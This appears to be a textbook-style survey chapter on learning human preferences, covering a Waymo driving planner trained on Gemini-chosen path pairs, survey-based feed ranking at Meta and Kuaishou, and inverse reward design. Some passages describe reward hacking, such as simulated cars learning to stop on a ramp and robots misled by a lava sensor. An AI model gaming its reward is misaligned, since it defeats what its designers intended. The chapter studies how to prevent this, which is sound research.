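In *VL-DPO*, Xu, Jerfel and colleagues (2026), most of them at Waymo, used a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, to choose between paths. Their planner proposes 12 paths for each scene. The model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives recent camera images, a top-down picture of each path, and the car's speed and route. The researchers prompt it to describe the scene, identify important objects, predict their movements and consider the risks before it picks a path. Pairing the chosen path with each of the others gives 11 pairs for DPO.

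Xu and colleagues evaluated the planner with Waymo's rater feedback score. Each test scene comes with three paths that human raters have scored from 0 to 10. A program matches the planner's path to one of these and bases the score on the raters' score for that path. Suppose raters gave 9 to slowing down behind a cyclist, 6 to stopping and 3 to squeezing past. A planned path that stays within a set distance of the slowing-down path gets a 9, and moving closer to it doesn't raise the score. Raters never see the planner's path, so a fault may not lower the score if it is too small to take the path outside that distance.

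The researchers also measured displacement error, the average distance over five seconds between the planned path and the path that raters liked best.

| Training after the initial model | Rater feedback score | Displacement error (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.29 | 3.19 |
| Gemini's pairs only | 7.44 | 3.79 |
| Imitating the top-rated path | 7.84 | 3.08 |
| Imitation, then human pairs | 8.01 | 2.67 |
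| Imitation, then Gemini's pairs | 8.16 | 2.88 |

Gemini's pairs improved the rater feedback score more than human pairs did. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is because Gemini's pairs give the planner more varied and systematic examples of what to avoid, while human data are limited and can be noisy.

The result doesn't show that Gemini judges driving better than people do. In each scene, the three paths rated by people give only 3 pairs, while Gemini's choice of one path out of 12 gives 11. Over the 2,037 training scenes, that is about 6,100 human pairs and 22,400 Gemini pairs. The pairs aren't all independent, so the difference in information is smaller than these counts suggest. Picking one path out of 12 conveys at most 3.6 bits, and ranking three paths conveys at most 2.6. The two sets also contain different paths. Gemini compared paths that the planner had proposed, which may have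 made its choices more useful for correcting the planner's mistakes. A fairer test would have people choose from the same 12 paths.

Other results in the paper are also evidence against Gemini having better judgement. When Xu and colleagues scored the path Gemini picked, without any further training, it averaged 7.30, barely above the 7.23 for the path the planner rated most likely. Human pairs led to a lower displacement error than Gemini's. Imitating the path that people rated highest accounts for 63 per cent of the improvement from 7.29 to 8.16. Gemini's pairs seem to work best as a supplement to human judgement.

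The advantage over human pairs is also only 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, measured on 479 scenes. As in the first version of NAVSIM, other traffic didn't react to the planned path, and the test couldn't show whether small errors would build up. For that reason, Yang and colleagues recommend treating such scores as auxiliary evidence.

It is unclear whose preferences the planner learned from Gemini. Gemini's choices reflect the text and images it was trained on, the feedback Google used to refine it, and the researchers' prompt, which emphasized hazards. The raters decide whether the result counts as an improvement, but they judged recorded scenes and didn't ride in the car. If Gemini and the raters both miss something, such as what hard braking feels like, the rater feedback score won't reflect it.

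In one of the paper's examples, a jaywalking pedestrian has almost finished crossing the road. The earlier planners behave cautiously, while the planner trained on Gemini's pairs chooses a path that Xu and colleagues describe as more efficient and human-like. Many passengers in Basu and colleagues' study preferred a car that drove more defensively than they did, so some of them might have chosen the cautious path, and the pedestrian might have too.

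## Learning what users value in recommender systems

A passenger can compare two drives in a few seconds, but users won't stop to judge every post in a feed. So feed operators have very few explicit judgements and an enormous record of behaviour, which is a doubtful guide to what people value. The problem is how to use the judgements to interpret the behaviour.

Stray and colleagues criticise platforms for correcting their feeds one problem at a time, as they did with clickbait. Each correction could take months or years. It could also create a new problem that was harder to measure, since a switch from clicks to time in the app might reduce clickbait but increase addiction. They propose four ways to learn values more directly:

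- **Better measures.** Operators could adopt established measures of well-being, which combine how people say they feel with facts about their lives.
- **Participation.** The people affected could help to design the system. In a food-donation service, drivers, donors, recipients and staff each helped to build a model of their own preferences, and the models then voted on how to allocate deliveries. The researchers reported a better distribution of food, and participants thought the result was fairer.
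- **Interactive learning.** Users could correct the system as they go, through controls designed for that purpose.
- **Informed judgement.** A platform could show people a summary of their past month, give them time to reflect, and ask how well it matched their goals.

The methods that platforms have tested on millions of users are narrower. They estimate what someone thinks of a single post or video.

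### Value as a hidden variable

Psychologists can't observe intelligence directly, so they infer it from answers to test questions. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, treat the value of a recommendation in the same way. In their model, a hidden variable *V* is 1 if the user values an item and 0 if not, and clicks, replies and other behaviours are noisy signs of it. The ranking objective is then

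P(*V* = 1 | everything the user did with the item)

To calculate this, the designer must know what at least one behaviour means. Milli and colleagues call that behaviour the anchor. For Twitter, they chose the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody presses it on a tweet they value. They rejected the "favourite" button as an anchor because people also use it to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation.

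They fitted the model to three days of data on notifications that recommended tweets, rather than data from the main feed. To illustrate the inference with invented numbers, suppose Twitter's algorithm chose 10,000 notifications and the designers assume that users valued half of them.

1. **Clicks.** Twitter had also sent some notifications at random, and the researchers assumed that users valued none of these. Suppose people click 4 per cent of the random notifications and 10 per cent of the chosen ones. At the 4 per cent rate, the 5,000 chosen notifications that users didn't value account for 200 of the 1,000 clicks. The other 800 come from valued notifications, so a click means an 80 per cent chance of value.
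2. **The anchor.** Suppose 50 of the 1,000 people who clicked then press "See less often". All 50 must be among the 200 who didn't value the tweet, so a quarter of that group press the button.
3. **Other behaviours.** Suppose 100 of the people who clicked also reply, and 2 of these press the button. If a quarter of those who don't value a tweet press it, the 2 presses stand for 8 people. The other 92 valued the tweet, so a reply means a 92 per cent chance of value.

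The last step assumes that replying doesn't change how likely someone is to press the button. If people who had just written an angry reply pressed it half the time, the 2 presses would represent only 4 people.

The designer also has to specify which behaviours affect one another. Milli and colleagues at first left out the connection between clicking and pressing the button, because a user can press it without clicking. Suppose that, in the example, 50 more people press the button without clicking. Then 100 of the 5,000 people who didn't value their notification have pressed it, or 2 per cent. If the model ignored clicks, each press would stand for 50 people, so the 2 presses among the 100 repliers would imply that none of them valued the tweet. On Twitter, the same omission made most behaviours look like evidence against value. Users were more likely to press the button after a click or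 an opening, probably because they needed to see the tweet to judge it.

| Behaviour | Chance of value if clicks and openings don't affect the button | Chance of value if they do |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked the notification inside the app | 31.6% | 65.2% |
| Opened it from the phone's home screen | 44.2% | 68.5% |
| Watched the video | 25.4% | 77.2% |
| Followed the link | 32.0% | 83.6% |
| Replied | 57.0% | 93.2% |
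| Stayed on the tweet for over 12 seconds | 24.5% | 94.8% |

The model can also account for how behaviours combine. If someone opened the notification from their home screen and then used the app for a long time, the estimated chance that they valued the notification was 90.6 per cent. If they clicked it inside the app and stayed for a long time, the chance was only 64.1 per cent, presumably because they were already using the app for other reasons. A weighted sum of behaviours would add the same amount for the long stay in both cases. In the model, a retweet was also stronger evidence of value than a reply, whereas the formula that Twitter released in 2023 gave a reply far more weight than a retweet. The two aren't strictly comparable, since the formula was for the main feed and may have served other aims.

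These percentages depend heavily on the assumption about random notifications. If users in the example had valued a fifth of the random notifications, the same click rates would imply that people click 20 per cent of the notifications they value and none of the others, so a click would prove that the user valued the notification. Milli and colleagues describe this part of the method as a rough heuristic. They add that if the algorithm had been built to attract clicks, its notifications would get more clicks for reasons unrelated to value.

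To validate the model, they checked that it ranked behaviours in a plausible order. They didn't report whether engagement rose, because engagement can't validate a measure that is meant to differ from it. The plausible ranking is weak evidence, since they had already revised the model when its results looked implausible. As a stronger test, they suggest checking whether the estimates predict what users say in surveys.

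### Asking a few viewers and predicting the rest

By then, platforms were already using survey answers for more than testing. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, five of which were using surveys about individual items. An operator can show a survey to a random sample of users, whereas a small minority often produces most of the likes and comments.

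The workshop participants also reported that one platform's models typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the answers they were meant to predict, which accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation. They added that answers depended on the wording. When platforms asked whether a post was worth the user's time, almost everyone chose 4 or 5 out of 5, because that is an easy standard to meet. YouTube once used a scale that ran from "not good" through "good" and "extremely good" to "absolutely outstanding", which leaves more room to distinguish among videos people liked.

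In 2026, Meta described in unusual detail how it uses surveys to rank Reels, Facebook's short videos. Each day it asks viewers in randomly chosen sessions, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", and gets thousands of answers on a scale from 1 to 5.

The people who answer Meta's surveys aren't typical of those who watch, so Meta weights the answers. Suppose frequent and occasional users each see 1,000 surveys. The frequent users give 40 answers, 20 of them favourable, and the occasional users give 10, 2 of them favourable. The raw share of favourable answers is 22 out of 50, or 44 per cent. If each occasional user's answer counts four times, the share falls to 35 per cent, the average of the two groups' shares. Weighting can't correct for differences within a group, so if the occasional users who answer are happier than those who ignore the survey, 35 per cent is still too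 high.

Thousands of answers are far too few to train a large ranking model from scratch, so Meta trains a small model that takes the main model's predictions, such as the chance of a like or a share, along with some additional information about the user and the video. The small model learns which combinations of these inputs go with a favourable answer. Meta adds the small model's score to the final ranking formula to give a modest boost to videos that seem a good match and demote those that seem a poor one. It also uses the scores earlier in the process to find candidate videos that suit a user's interests.

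Meta compared the survey model with the rules it had previously used to guess people's interests. Precision, the share of predicted matches that were correct, rose from 48.3 to 63.2 per cent. Recall, the share of true matches that it found, rose from 45.4 to 66.1 per cent, and overall accuracy rose from 59.5 to 71.5 per cent. Together these figures imply that about 39 per cent of the videos in the test really matched the viewer's interests. For every 1,000 videos, that gives roughly:

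| Out of 1,000 videos | Earlier rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Matches correctly identified | 178 | 260 |
| Matches missed | 215 | 133 |
| Videos wrongly identified as matches | 191 | 151 |

The earlier rules were a weak baseline. Always predicting "no match" would have been right about 61 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the rules were. The survey model is clearly better than both, but more than a third of the matches it predicts are wrong.

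Meta then tested the new ranking on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4 per cent, low ratings fell by 6.84 per cent and total engagement rose by 5.2 per cent. Likes, shares and follows increased, and people saw more niche videos and fewer generic popular ones. Besbes and colleagues' model of niche tastes would predict this shift towards niche videos when a platform considers how much people like a video as well as whether they watch it.

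### Three questions, three kinds of answer

Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, also at Meta, asked users of a large social media platform how likely they were to return "to view more posts like this" (*Retentive Relevance*, presented in 2026). For comparison, they asked other users either the interest question from Reels or whether the video had been worth their time. They collected between 58,000 and 77,000 answers to each question across 18 countries.

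The researchers tested which answer best predicted whether someone came back the next day. A model given the person's past 28 days of activity, what they had done that day and how they had reacted to the video was right 78.0 per cent of the time. Adding the answer about returning raised this to 83.0 per cent. Adding the answer about interests (78.2 per cent) or time well spent (78.0 per cent) did not significantly improve accuracy.

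One answer about one video adds an impressive amount to a month of data. But people who say they will come back may just know their own habits, as a smoker can correctly predict buying another packet while wishing to quit. The result shows that the question measures return, as the researchers intended, but not whether people are glad to return.

Bakhshi and colleagues trained a model to predict the answers and used its predictions to adjust the ranking. If *p* is the predicted chance that a user would say they were likely to return, then

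new score = old score + α, if *p* is above 0.76

new score = old score − β(0.38 − *p*), if *p* is below 0.38

The score doesn't change between the two thresholds. This limits the damage from uncertain predictions, since the answers are so hard to predict. In a 14-day test, sessions per user rose by 0.03 per cent, while "not interested" responses fell by 2.6 per cent and reported content fell by 1.36 per cent.

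*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the most direct question of the three. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, asks viewers "Are you satisfied with this video?", and they can answer satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain. The company shows the question on about 0.5 per cent of views, and viewers click an answer fewer than 2 per cent of the times it appears, which gives less than one answer for every 10,000 views.

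If engineers mixed these answers into the training data, the behavioural data would outweigh them. Li and colleagues therefore give the survey its own small set of parameters, which the main ranking model can use but only survey answers can change. They also train the main model with a version of direct preference optimisation (DPO), using pairs of videos that received different answers. DPO normally compares the model with a fixed reference policy, but here the reference is the survey model, which keeps learning from new answers. The main model's loss shrinks as it separates the satisfying video from the unsatisfying one more strongly than the survey model does.

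| | Meta | Bakhshi and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the video match your interests? | Will you return for more like this? | Are you satisfied with the video? |
| Who may see it | Viewers in randomly chosen sessions | Viewers of random videos, including ones they skipped | Viewers who have watched 7 seconds or half the video |
| Test | Over 10 million users | 14 days | 7 days, in two parts of the service |
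| Survey answers | High ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.84% | No change reported | Satisfied +0.9% and +0.5%, dissatisfied −0.7% and −1.1% |
| Engagement | +5.2% in total | Likes +0.17% | Watch time +0.6% and +0.5% |
| Return | Improved, no figure given | Sessions +0.03% | Seven-day retention measure +0.04% in both |

The differences between the columns don't show which question is best, because the platforms, existing rankings and adjustment strengths also differed. Who may answer probably matters too. Someone who abandons a misleading video after three seconds never sees Kuaishou's question, so the company learns about that disappointment only from the skip.

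The researchers also disagree about how closely good survey answers should match behaviour. Li and colleagues support their survey by showing that satisfied viewers watched and interacted more than usual, and dissatisfied viewers less. Bakhshi and colleagues emphasise that their survey's answers share little information with likes, shares and other behaviour. Some agreement is reassuring because it suggests that people aren't answering at random, but a survey that agreed completely with behaviour would add no information.

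### Surveys that also bring people back

In all three tests, the new ranking improved both engagement and return. This helps users to the extent that it makes platforms willing to adopt the surveys. The results also reflect what platforms look for. Meta presents every use of its survey model as a success because retention improved, and Bakhshi and colleagues recommend their question over the others because it predicts return.

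Suppose one change to a feed raises satisfaction by 1 per cent and return visits slightly, and another raises satisfaction by 4 per cent but lowers return visits slightly. An operator that won't accept lower retention will launch only the first, so users miss the larger gain in satisfaction. Outsiders are also more likely to read about the first change than the second, so published results can't show how often satisfaction and retention conflict. In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that surveys helped retention. Several platforms had told them that at least one of their survey models was correlated with long-term retention and that others weren't.

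Operators can choose which survey question to ask as well as which change to make. According to former Facebook employees, the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a controversial change. The survey then makes it look as if users support a decision the company had already made.

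There is a case for requiring that retention not fall, since an operator has good reason to doubt people's praise for a feed they then stop opening. But a steady return rate doesn't show that the feed is good for them. In the two-self model of impulsive viewing, users keep returning while their sessions lose almost all their value.

Some of the conflict may also come from tests that were too short. Bakhshi and colleagues tested for 14 days, and Li and colleagues for 7. Facebook removed some of the quality measures from one group's ranking, mainly those against clickbait and pages full of advertisements. After a month, this group was viewing about 0.4 per cent more posts than other users, but after two years it was less active. An operator that judged the quality measures by a test of one or two weeks might have dropped them and later lost users.

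Asking about one video also can't show that someone wishes they had gone to bed an hour earlier. The informed judgement that Stray and colleagues propose would cover this, but it is hard to optimise for. Cunningham and colleagues found that most ranking changes affected people's satisfaction with a platform too little to measure. In 2018, Facebook began to favour posts that led to what it called meaningful social interactions, partly to improve well-being. It then surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general well-being between those with the new ranking and those who had gone six months without it. This could mean that the ranking didn't help, or that a feed is too small a part of most people's lives for such a survey to detect its effect. Surveys about a whole session are a compromise. For example, YouTube has asked viewers whether that day's homepage had too many clickbait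 videos or too few new topics.

### Teaching a feed by refusing

Users can also try to train a feed by ignoring what they don't want to see more of. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) calculates how far ahead they would have to plan for this to be worthwhile.

His model builds on Kleinberg and colleagues' division of the user into two selves. The reflective self decides whether to start an item, and the impulsive self determines how long the user keeps watching. The platform tries to maximize viewing time. Items are either tempting or rewarding. Tempting items keep everyone watching longer, but the user in the model values rewarding ones more. Other users do prefer the tempting items, so the platform recommends those until it learns that this user is different.

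Suppose a tempting item is worth 8 to the user and a rewarding one is worth 10. A user who accepts whatever comes gets 8 each time. A user who refuses the first tempting item gets nothing in that round and 10 in each round afterwards. Refusing costs 8 at once and gains 2 per round later, so it takes four more rounds to break even. In general, where *r* is the value of an item, the user has to plan over more than

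*r*(rewarding) ÷ (*r*(rewarding) − *r*(tempting))

rounds, which here is 10 ÷ 2 = 5. Users who don't look that far ahead will take the tempting item every time, and the platform will have no reason to offer anything else. If the tempting item were worth 9.5, they would need to plan over 20 rounds. The burden is therefore heaviest when the difference is small, although those users also lose the least in each round by giving up.

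A button that signals disinterest makes this easier, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance. Instead of refusing the tempting item outright, the user in this example can press the button and still accept the item some of the time. Suppose tempting items last twice as long as rewarding ones, and pressing the button reduces the value the user gets by 0.5. The user can then accept the tempting item just under half the time, for an average value of about 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 in the first round. That is 4.5 less than usual, compared with 8 less without the button, and the number of rounds they have to plan over falls from 5 to 3.25.

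Shirali uses no data from real users, and the model makes their task easier than it is in practice. It assumes that people know how much they value each item and that the platform has already learned how each type of user behaves. In this example, a single refusal is enough to change the recommendations. Real users have to guess how the system will interpret a skipped video, and they may have to skip many before their recommendations change.

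### Controls that few people use

Buttons of this kind already exist on most platforms, but Cunningham and colleagues report that only a few per cent of users typically use the controls over ranking, apart from following accounts. Defaults have a much stronger effect. When Meta let people hide the like counts on posts, 0.72 per cent did so. When it hid the counts by default, 35 per cent left them hidden. Low use of the controls is therefore weak evidence that people are content with their feeds.

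Feedback from a few people can improve the feed for everyone else. At Facebook, negative reactions were about 0.5 per cent as common as positive ones. Even so, when the company trained a model to predict dislikes and used it in ranking, the share of posts that people rated worth their time rose by 3.3 per cent, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10 per cent. As with the anchor on Twitter, a rare signal with a clear meaning was also useful for ranking posts that had not received it. Groups can abuse such signals by reporting or hiding posts to suppress views they oppose, so some platforms limit how much any one person's reports count.

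Someone who hides a video of a football match might dislike football, that team, the commentator or spoilers, and a "Not interested" button doesn't record which. Meta has begun to let people explain in their own words. *Facebook надає користувачам більше контролю над своїм алгоритмом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, says that Meta's "Your Algorithm" feature reached Instagram's Reels in December 2025 and the app's main feed and Explore page in June 2026. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes its arrival on Facebook that October. Users can add or remove topics from the interests the system has inferred, or tell a chatbot what they want. When they mark a post as interesting or not, Facebook may also ask what they liked or disliked about it. Facebook says recommendations change in real time.

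The follow-up question may be more useful than the chatbot, because it comes when someone has just seen a post they have an opinion about. In 2024, participants at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop thought a conversational assistant might solve the problem of unused controls, but doubted that people who rarely press a button would write whole sentences.

### Feeds built from an interview

Even people willing to describe the feed they want may not know what to ask for. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, call this the articulation gap. Someone may ask for funny posts, for instance, and realise only after seeing the feed that they didn't mean political satire. Preference-based learning started from a similar observation in robotics, that people can recognise a good result more easily than specify it.

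Popowski and colleagues' solution is to have a language model interview the user. The interview covers the feed's purpose, then its topics, and finally the tone, format or level of detail of its posts. Each question comes with examples. After each answer, the user marks the preference as mild, normal or essential. The system turns the conversation into a detailed description of the feed, which a language model uses to filter and rate posts. One participant asked for news about "my community", and a follow-up question about its location led to a feed covering north-east Ohio.

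To test this, the researchers asked 400 people to describe a feed they wanted. Half then did the interview, while the other half wrote a second description, with written advice to think about purpose, topics, feelings and things to avoid. Each person then saw the top 20 posts from both of their feeds, drawn from up to 20,000 posts on the social network Bluesky, without being told which was which.

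| Second feed came from | Preferred second feed | No preference | Preferred first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written advice | 33% | 37% | 28% |

Among those with a preference, 62 per cent chose the interview feed. People also liked 56 per cent of its posts, compared with 50 per cent in their first feed, and disliked 22 per cent, compared with 28. Written advice made no significant difference, and many people who received it ended up with two very similar feeds. People seem to need specific questions and examples, not just a list of things to consider. The interview took longer than writing a second description, but people found it no more mentally demanding and slightly less frustrating.

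The study compared the interview feed with each person's own first attempt, so it doesn't show that people would prefer an interview feed to the one a platform gives them. The interview may also have changed people's standards. Those who had done it rated posts from their first feed lower than the other group did, perhaps because they had thought harder about what they wanted. Popowski and colleagues allowed for this in their analysis, and posts from the interview feed were still rated higher. But participants were paid about 11 dollars for a 40-minute session and judged each feed once, so the study didn't test whether they would choose to keep using it.

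Many of the people who preferred their first feed complained that the interview feed was repetitive. Others found posts in it that were unrelated to what they wanted. One participant had asked for *Star Wars* posts both times and got more of them from the first, simpler description. The collection probably had too few *Star Wars* posts that also met all the other preferences from the interview, so the system chose posts that met the other preferences instead. The interviewer couldn't see which posts were available and so couldn't warn people when few matched what they were asking for.

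## Inferring what the designer meant and expected

An engineer writes a reward function with particular situations in mind, just as someone who asks for a feed of funny posts is thinking of particular jokes. A system that takes the written reward as its objective will behave as if whatever the engineer left out doesn't matter. It could instead treat the reward as evidence of what the engineer wanted, and consider other objectives that would have led the engineer to write the same reward.

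### A reward written for a yard without lava

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer called Alice who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She expects only grass and dirt paths, so her reward covers only those. The robot then comes across lava, which the reward doesn't penalise, so a robot that maximises the reward drives straight through.

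In the yard Alice had in mind, a reward with a lava penalty would have produced the same behaviour as one without. Her choice is evidence that she prefers dirt to grass, but it gives no information about lava. Inverse reward design turns this reasoning into a formula. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they designed for:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β*V*)

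*V* is the average return, measured by the true reward, of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment. β measures how good the designer is at choosing. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and at high values she nearly always chooses one of the best rewards available. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward:

P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(true reward) × exp(β*V*) ÷ *Z*

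P(true reward) is the probability of a true reward before anyone has seen the written reward. *Z* is the sum of exp(β*V*) over all the rewards the designer could have written. Without *Z*, a true reward that gave everything a high score would seem to explain any choice she made.

Suppose the robot can reach the target over 6 squares of dirt or 4 squares of grass. Alice chooses between a reward that sends the robot over the dirt and one that sends it over the grass, and she picks the first. If a square of dirt is worth −1 to her and a square of grass −3, the dirt route is worth −6 and the grass route −12. With β = 0.5, she would pick the first reward 95 per cent of the time. If dirt is worth −3 and grass −1, the routes are worth −18 and −4, and she would pick it about 0.1 per cent of the time. Her choice is therefore strong evidence that she prefers dirt. But it is no evidence of how she values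 lava, because neither route crosses any, so these percentages would be the same whether a square of lava was worth 0, −100 or +100 to her.

*Z* is impractical to compute exactly when there are many possible rewards, because it requires working out how the robot would behave under each one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either estimate *Z* from a sample of rewards or avoid it by treating the written reward as a set of demonstrations. In the second approach, the robot works out what the written reward would make it do in the training yard, then learns as if Alice had demonstrated that behaviour β times.

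### Planning for the worst candidate

Suppose in the real yard the robot can go straight to the target over 2 squares of dirt and 1 of lava, or go around the lava over 6 squares of dirt.

| What a square of lava is worth to Alice | Straight through | Around |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −6 |
| −100 | −102 | −6 |
| +100 | +98 | −6 |
| Average of the three | −2 | −6 |
| Worst of the three | −102 | −6 |

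A robot that follows the written reward goes through the lava. A robot that averages over the three possibilities also goes through it, because the possible penalty and the possible bonus cancel out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which goes around the lava.

For the same reason, the robot would go around a pot of gold if Alice hadn't mentioned gold. How much the robot gives up by being this cautious depends on which possibilities it considers. The car that gets a reward of 1 per kilometre and a penalty for a crash is an example. If its designer tested it only where it never crashed, a written penalty of 100 is equally consistent with a true penalty of 500,000. A car that planned for the worse of the two would stay parked unless it could drive 500,000 kilometres per crash, which may be the caution its designer wants. But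 if the possibilities also included a penalty of a trillion, the car would never drive at all.

Planning for the worst case also requires a reference point, because rewards have meaning only in comparison with each other. Suppose option A beats option B by 5 points under one possible reward and loses to it by 1 under another. If B counts as zero, A's worst case is −1, so the robot picks B. If A counts as zero, B's worst case is −5, so the robot picks A. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points, and the average behaviour in the training environment worked best, probably because their test maps were similar to the training maps. Using the robot's starting position instead makes it stay put when it is very uncertain, which may suit a robot in an unfamiliar yard but not a car on a motorway.

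### Tests in Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a simulated grid they call Lavaland. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and 5 per cent of the test map was lava. They measured how often the robot entered lava.

In the simplest version, the robot had a lava detector, but nothing in the training map showed how heavily lava should count. In another version, which modelled reward hacking, the robot had two terrain sensors that always agreed during training. On the test map, lava registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. In both versions, robots that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that followed the written reward.

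A designer who forgets about lava probably won't build a lava detector, so two harder versions of the experiment replaced the detector with 50 noisy measurements of each square. When the written reward was a weighted sum of these measurements, the results were much the same as before. When the reward depended on a classifier that labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, every method did worse. The classifier could label lava as a target before the robot began to plan, which removed the evidence that the square was unusual.

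The researchers chose the written rewards themselves, some at random, so the experiments didn't test whether real designers' mistakes fit the formula. The method also assumes that the written reward works well at least where the designer tried it. Booth and colleagues' study of trial-and-error reward design offers some support for this, because many participants' rewards were valid in the easiest layouts but not in harder ones. But some rewards were wrong even in the easiest layouts, and inverse reward design would treat the bad behaviour they produced there as something the designer wanted.

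### Going back to the designer

A robot that is unsure about lava could ask about it instead of always avoiding it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected such follow-up questions to be key. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), Mindermann, Shah and colleagues had the system choose the most informative questions to ask the designer, each a comparison between reward functions. Each answer updates the probabilities just as a written reward does. Comparing two poor rewards can also reveal things that the designer's best attempt doesn't, such as which of two bad outcomes is worse. This approach did substantially better than ordinary inverse reward design in test environments.

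Alternatively, designers can write a separate reward for each environment instead of one formula for all of them. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) treats each of these rewards as evidence about a single true reward. This approach reduced the work for designers and led to better behaviour overall.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* keeps the written reward and learns a correction to add to it. A judge compares trajectories from a system trained on the current reward with trajectories from a reference policy. When the judge agrees with the written reward, training keeps the correction close to zero. When the judge disagrees, training favors lowering the rejected trajectory's reward over raising the preferred one's, because reward hacking usually comes from rewarding something too much. In the highway task where cars trained on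 a reward for average speed learned to stop on the ramp, the correction would mostly reduce the reward for stopping there.

On a set of tasks known for reward hacking, this approach took substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch, though the judge was a program that followed the Bradley–Terry formula. Inverse reward design isn't suited to these tasks because it relies on the written reward working well in training, and their written rewards led to bad behaviour from the start.

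### Two switches

Alice understood how the robot moved but was wrong about where it would go. A user can also be wrong about what the robot's actions do. *Goal Alignment* (2023) argues that anything users tell a system depends on what they believe about the system, and that most research on the problem had overlooked this. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) build a theory of reward functions on that idea.

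In this theory, a user starts with expectations about outcomes and then writes a reward they believe will produce them. Each expectation has a set of situations and a limit on how often the robot should be in them, with later visits counting for less. "Never enter the puddle" means a frequency of exactly 0, and "get to the door" means a frequency above 0. The full list is the user's expectation set. People don't need to have numbers in mind, as long as their expectations could take this form. Asking users for the whole list wouldn't work well, because it could be extremely long and they would leave out anything they thought impossible, such as the robot jumping onto a table.

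Two definitions connect expectations to rewards:

- A reward is human-sufficient if every policy that the user thinks the robot might choose would meet all the expectations, provided the world works as the user believes.
- A human-sufficient reward is misspecified if, in the world as it really is, at least one policy that maximises it fails to meet an expectation.

Under these definitions, a user can reason perfectly and still write a misspecified reward. Suppose a robot can press one of two switches, one leading to a safe place and the other to an unsafe place, and can do nothing further once it arrives. The user wants the robot to end up safe and believes the left switch leads to the safe place, but the right switch does. The reward depends only on the robot's situation and action, so the user can only choose how much reward to give for pressing each switch.

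| Switch that pays more | What the user expects | Does the user accept this reward? | What really happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | The robot ends up safe | Yes | It ends up unsafe |
| Right | The robot ends up unsafe | No | It ends up safe |
| Neither | It could end up in either place | No | It could end up in either place |

The only reward the user would accept leads to the outcome they want to avoid. Mechergui and Sreedharan use this example to prove that there may be no reward function that is both human-sufficient and works in the real world. They conclude that inverse reward design can't handle such cases, because it looks for one true reward that applies both in the environment the designer had in mind and in the real one. But the expectation that the robot should end up safe, whichever switch leads there, applies in both.

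The proof relies on rewarding the robot for pressing a switch, not for where it ends up. If the reward could depend on the outcome, the user could give a reward of 1 for reaching the safe place. The user would expect the robot to press the left switch, but it would press the right switch and end up safe. The example therefore also supports rewarding outcomes, as Knox and colleagues recommend for driving.

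Rewarding outcomes doesn't solve the more common problem that users don't mention what they think can't happen. Someone who believes a robot can't climb onto the table has no reason to penalise it for doing so. A suitable reward exists, and the user would accept it if someone suggested it, but they wouldn't think to write it.

### Finding out which expectations matter

Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm infers the expectations behind the written reward. It considers only two kinds of expectation, places to visit and places to avoid, and it requires a complete model of how the user believes the world works.

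1. **List what the user may want visited.** In the user's model, the algorithm finds every place that all of the best policies pass through. If one of the best policies skipped a place, a user who needed the robot to go there wouldn't have accepted the reward.
2. **List what the user may want avoided.** These are the places that none of the best policies enters.
3. **Look for a policy in the real world.** The algorithm searches for one that visits everything on the first list and nothing on the second. If it can't meet all these conditions, it finds the policy that comes closest and notes which conditions that policy breaks.
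4. **Ask about a conflict.** The question is "Do I need to visit this place?" or "Do I need to avoid it?" If the user says yes, the condition becomes compulsory. If they say no, the algorithm drops it.
5. **Repeat** until a policy meets all the remaining conditions, or until it is clear that none can.

Each search is a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns. Here, the unknowns are how often the robot takes each action in each situation.

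Suppose a user asks a robot to fetch something from a storeroom, and the shortest route the user knows goes through the hall. The hall and the storeroom go on the first list, and a workshop goes on the second. But the hall is locked, and the robot can reach the storeroom only through the workshop. The algorithm asks the user whether the robot needs to visit the hall and whether it needs to avoid the workshop. If the user doesn't mind either way, the robot goes through the workshop. If the workshop is off limits, the algorithm reports that it can't do what the user wants.

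If the hall is open, the robot goes that way without asking, even if the workshop is a much faster route that the user doesn't know about. The final search counts only broken conditions and doesn't try to increase the written reward. The robot therefore does what the user expected where possible and misses improvements that would have surprised them.

### Five grid worlds

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on five kinds of simulated grid. In each, the user either didn't know about a feature, such as a moving walkway, or was wrong about the location of obstacles, doors, puddles or paths. A program that knew the user's true expectations answered the algorithm's questions. They compared the algorithm with a simplified version of inverse reward design, which asks no questions. The table shows averages for the largest grid of each kind.

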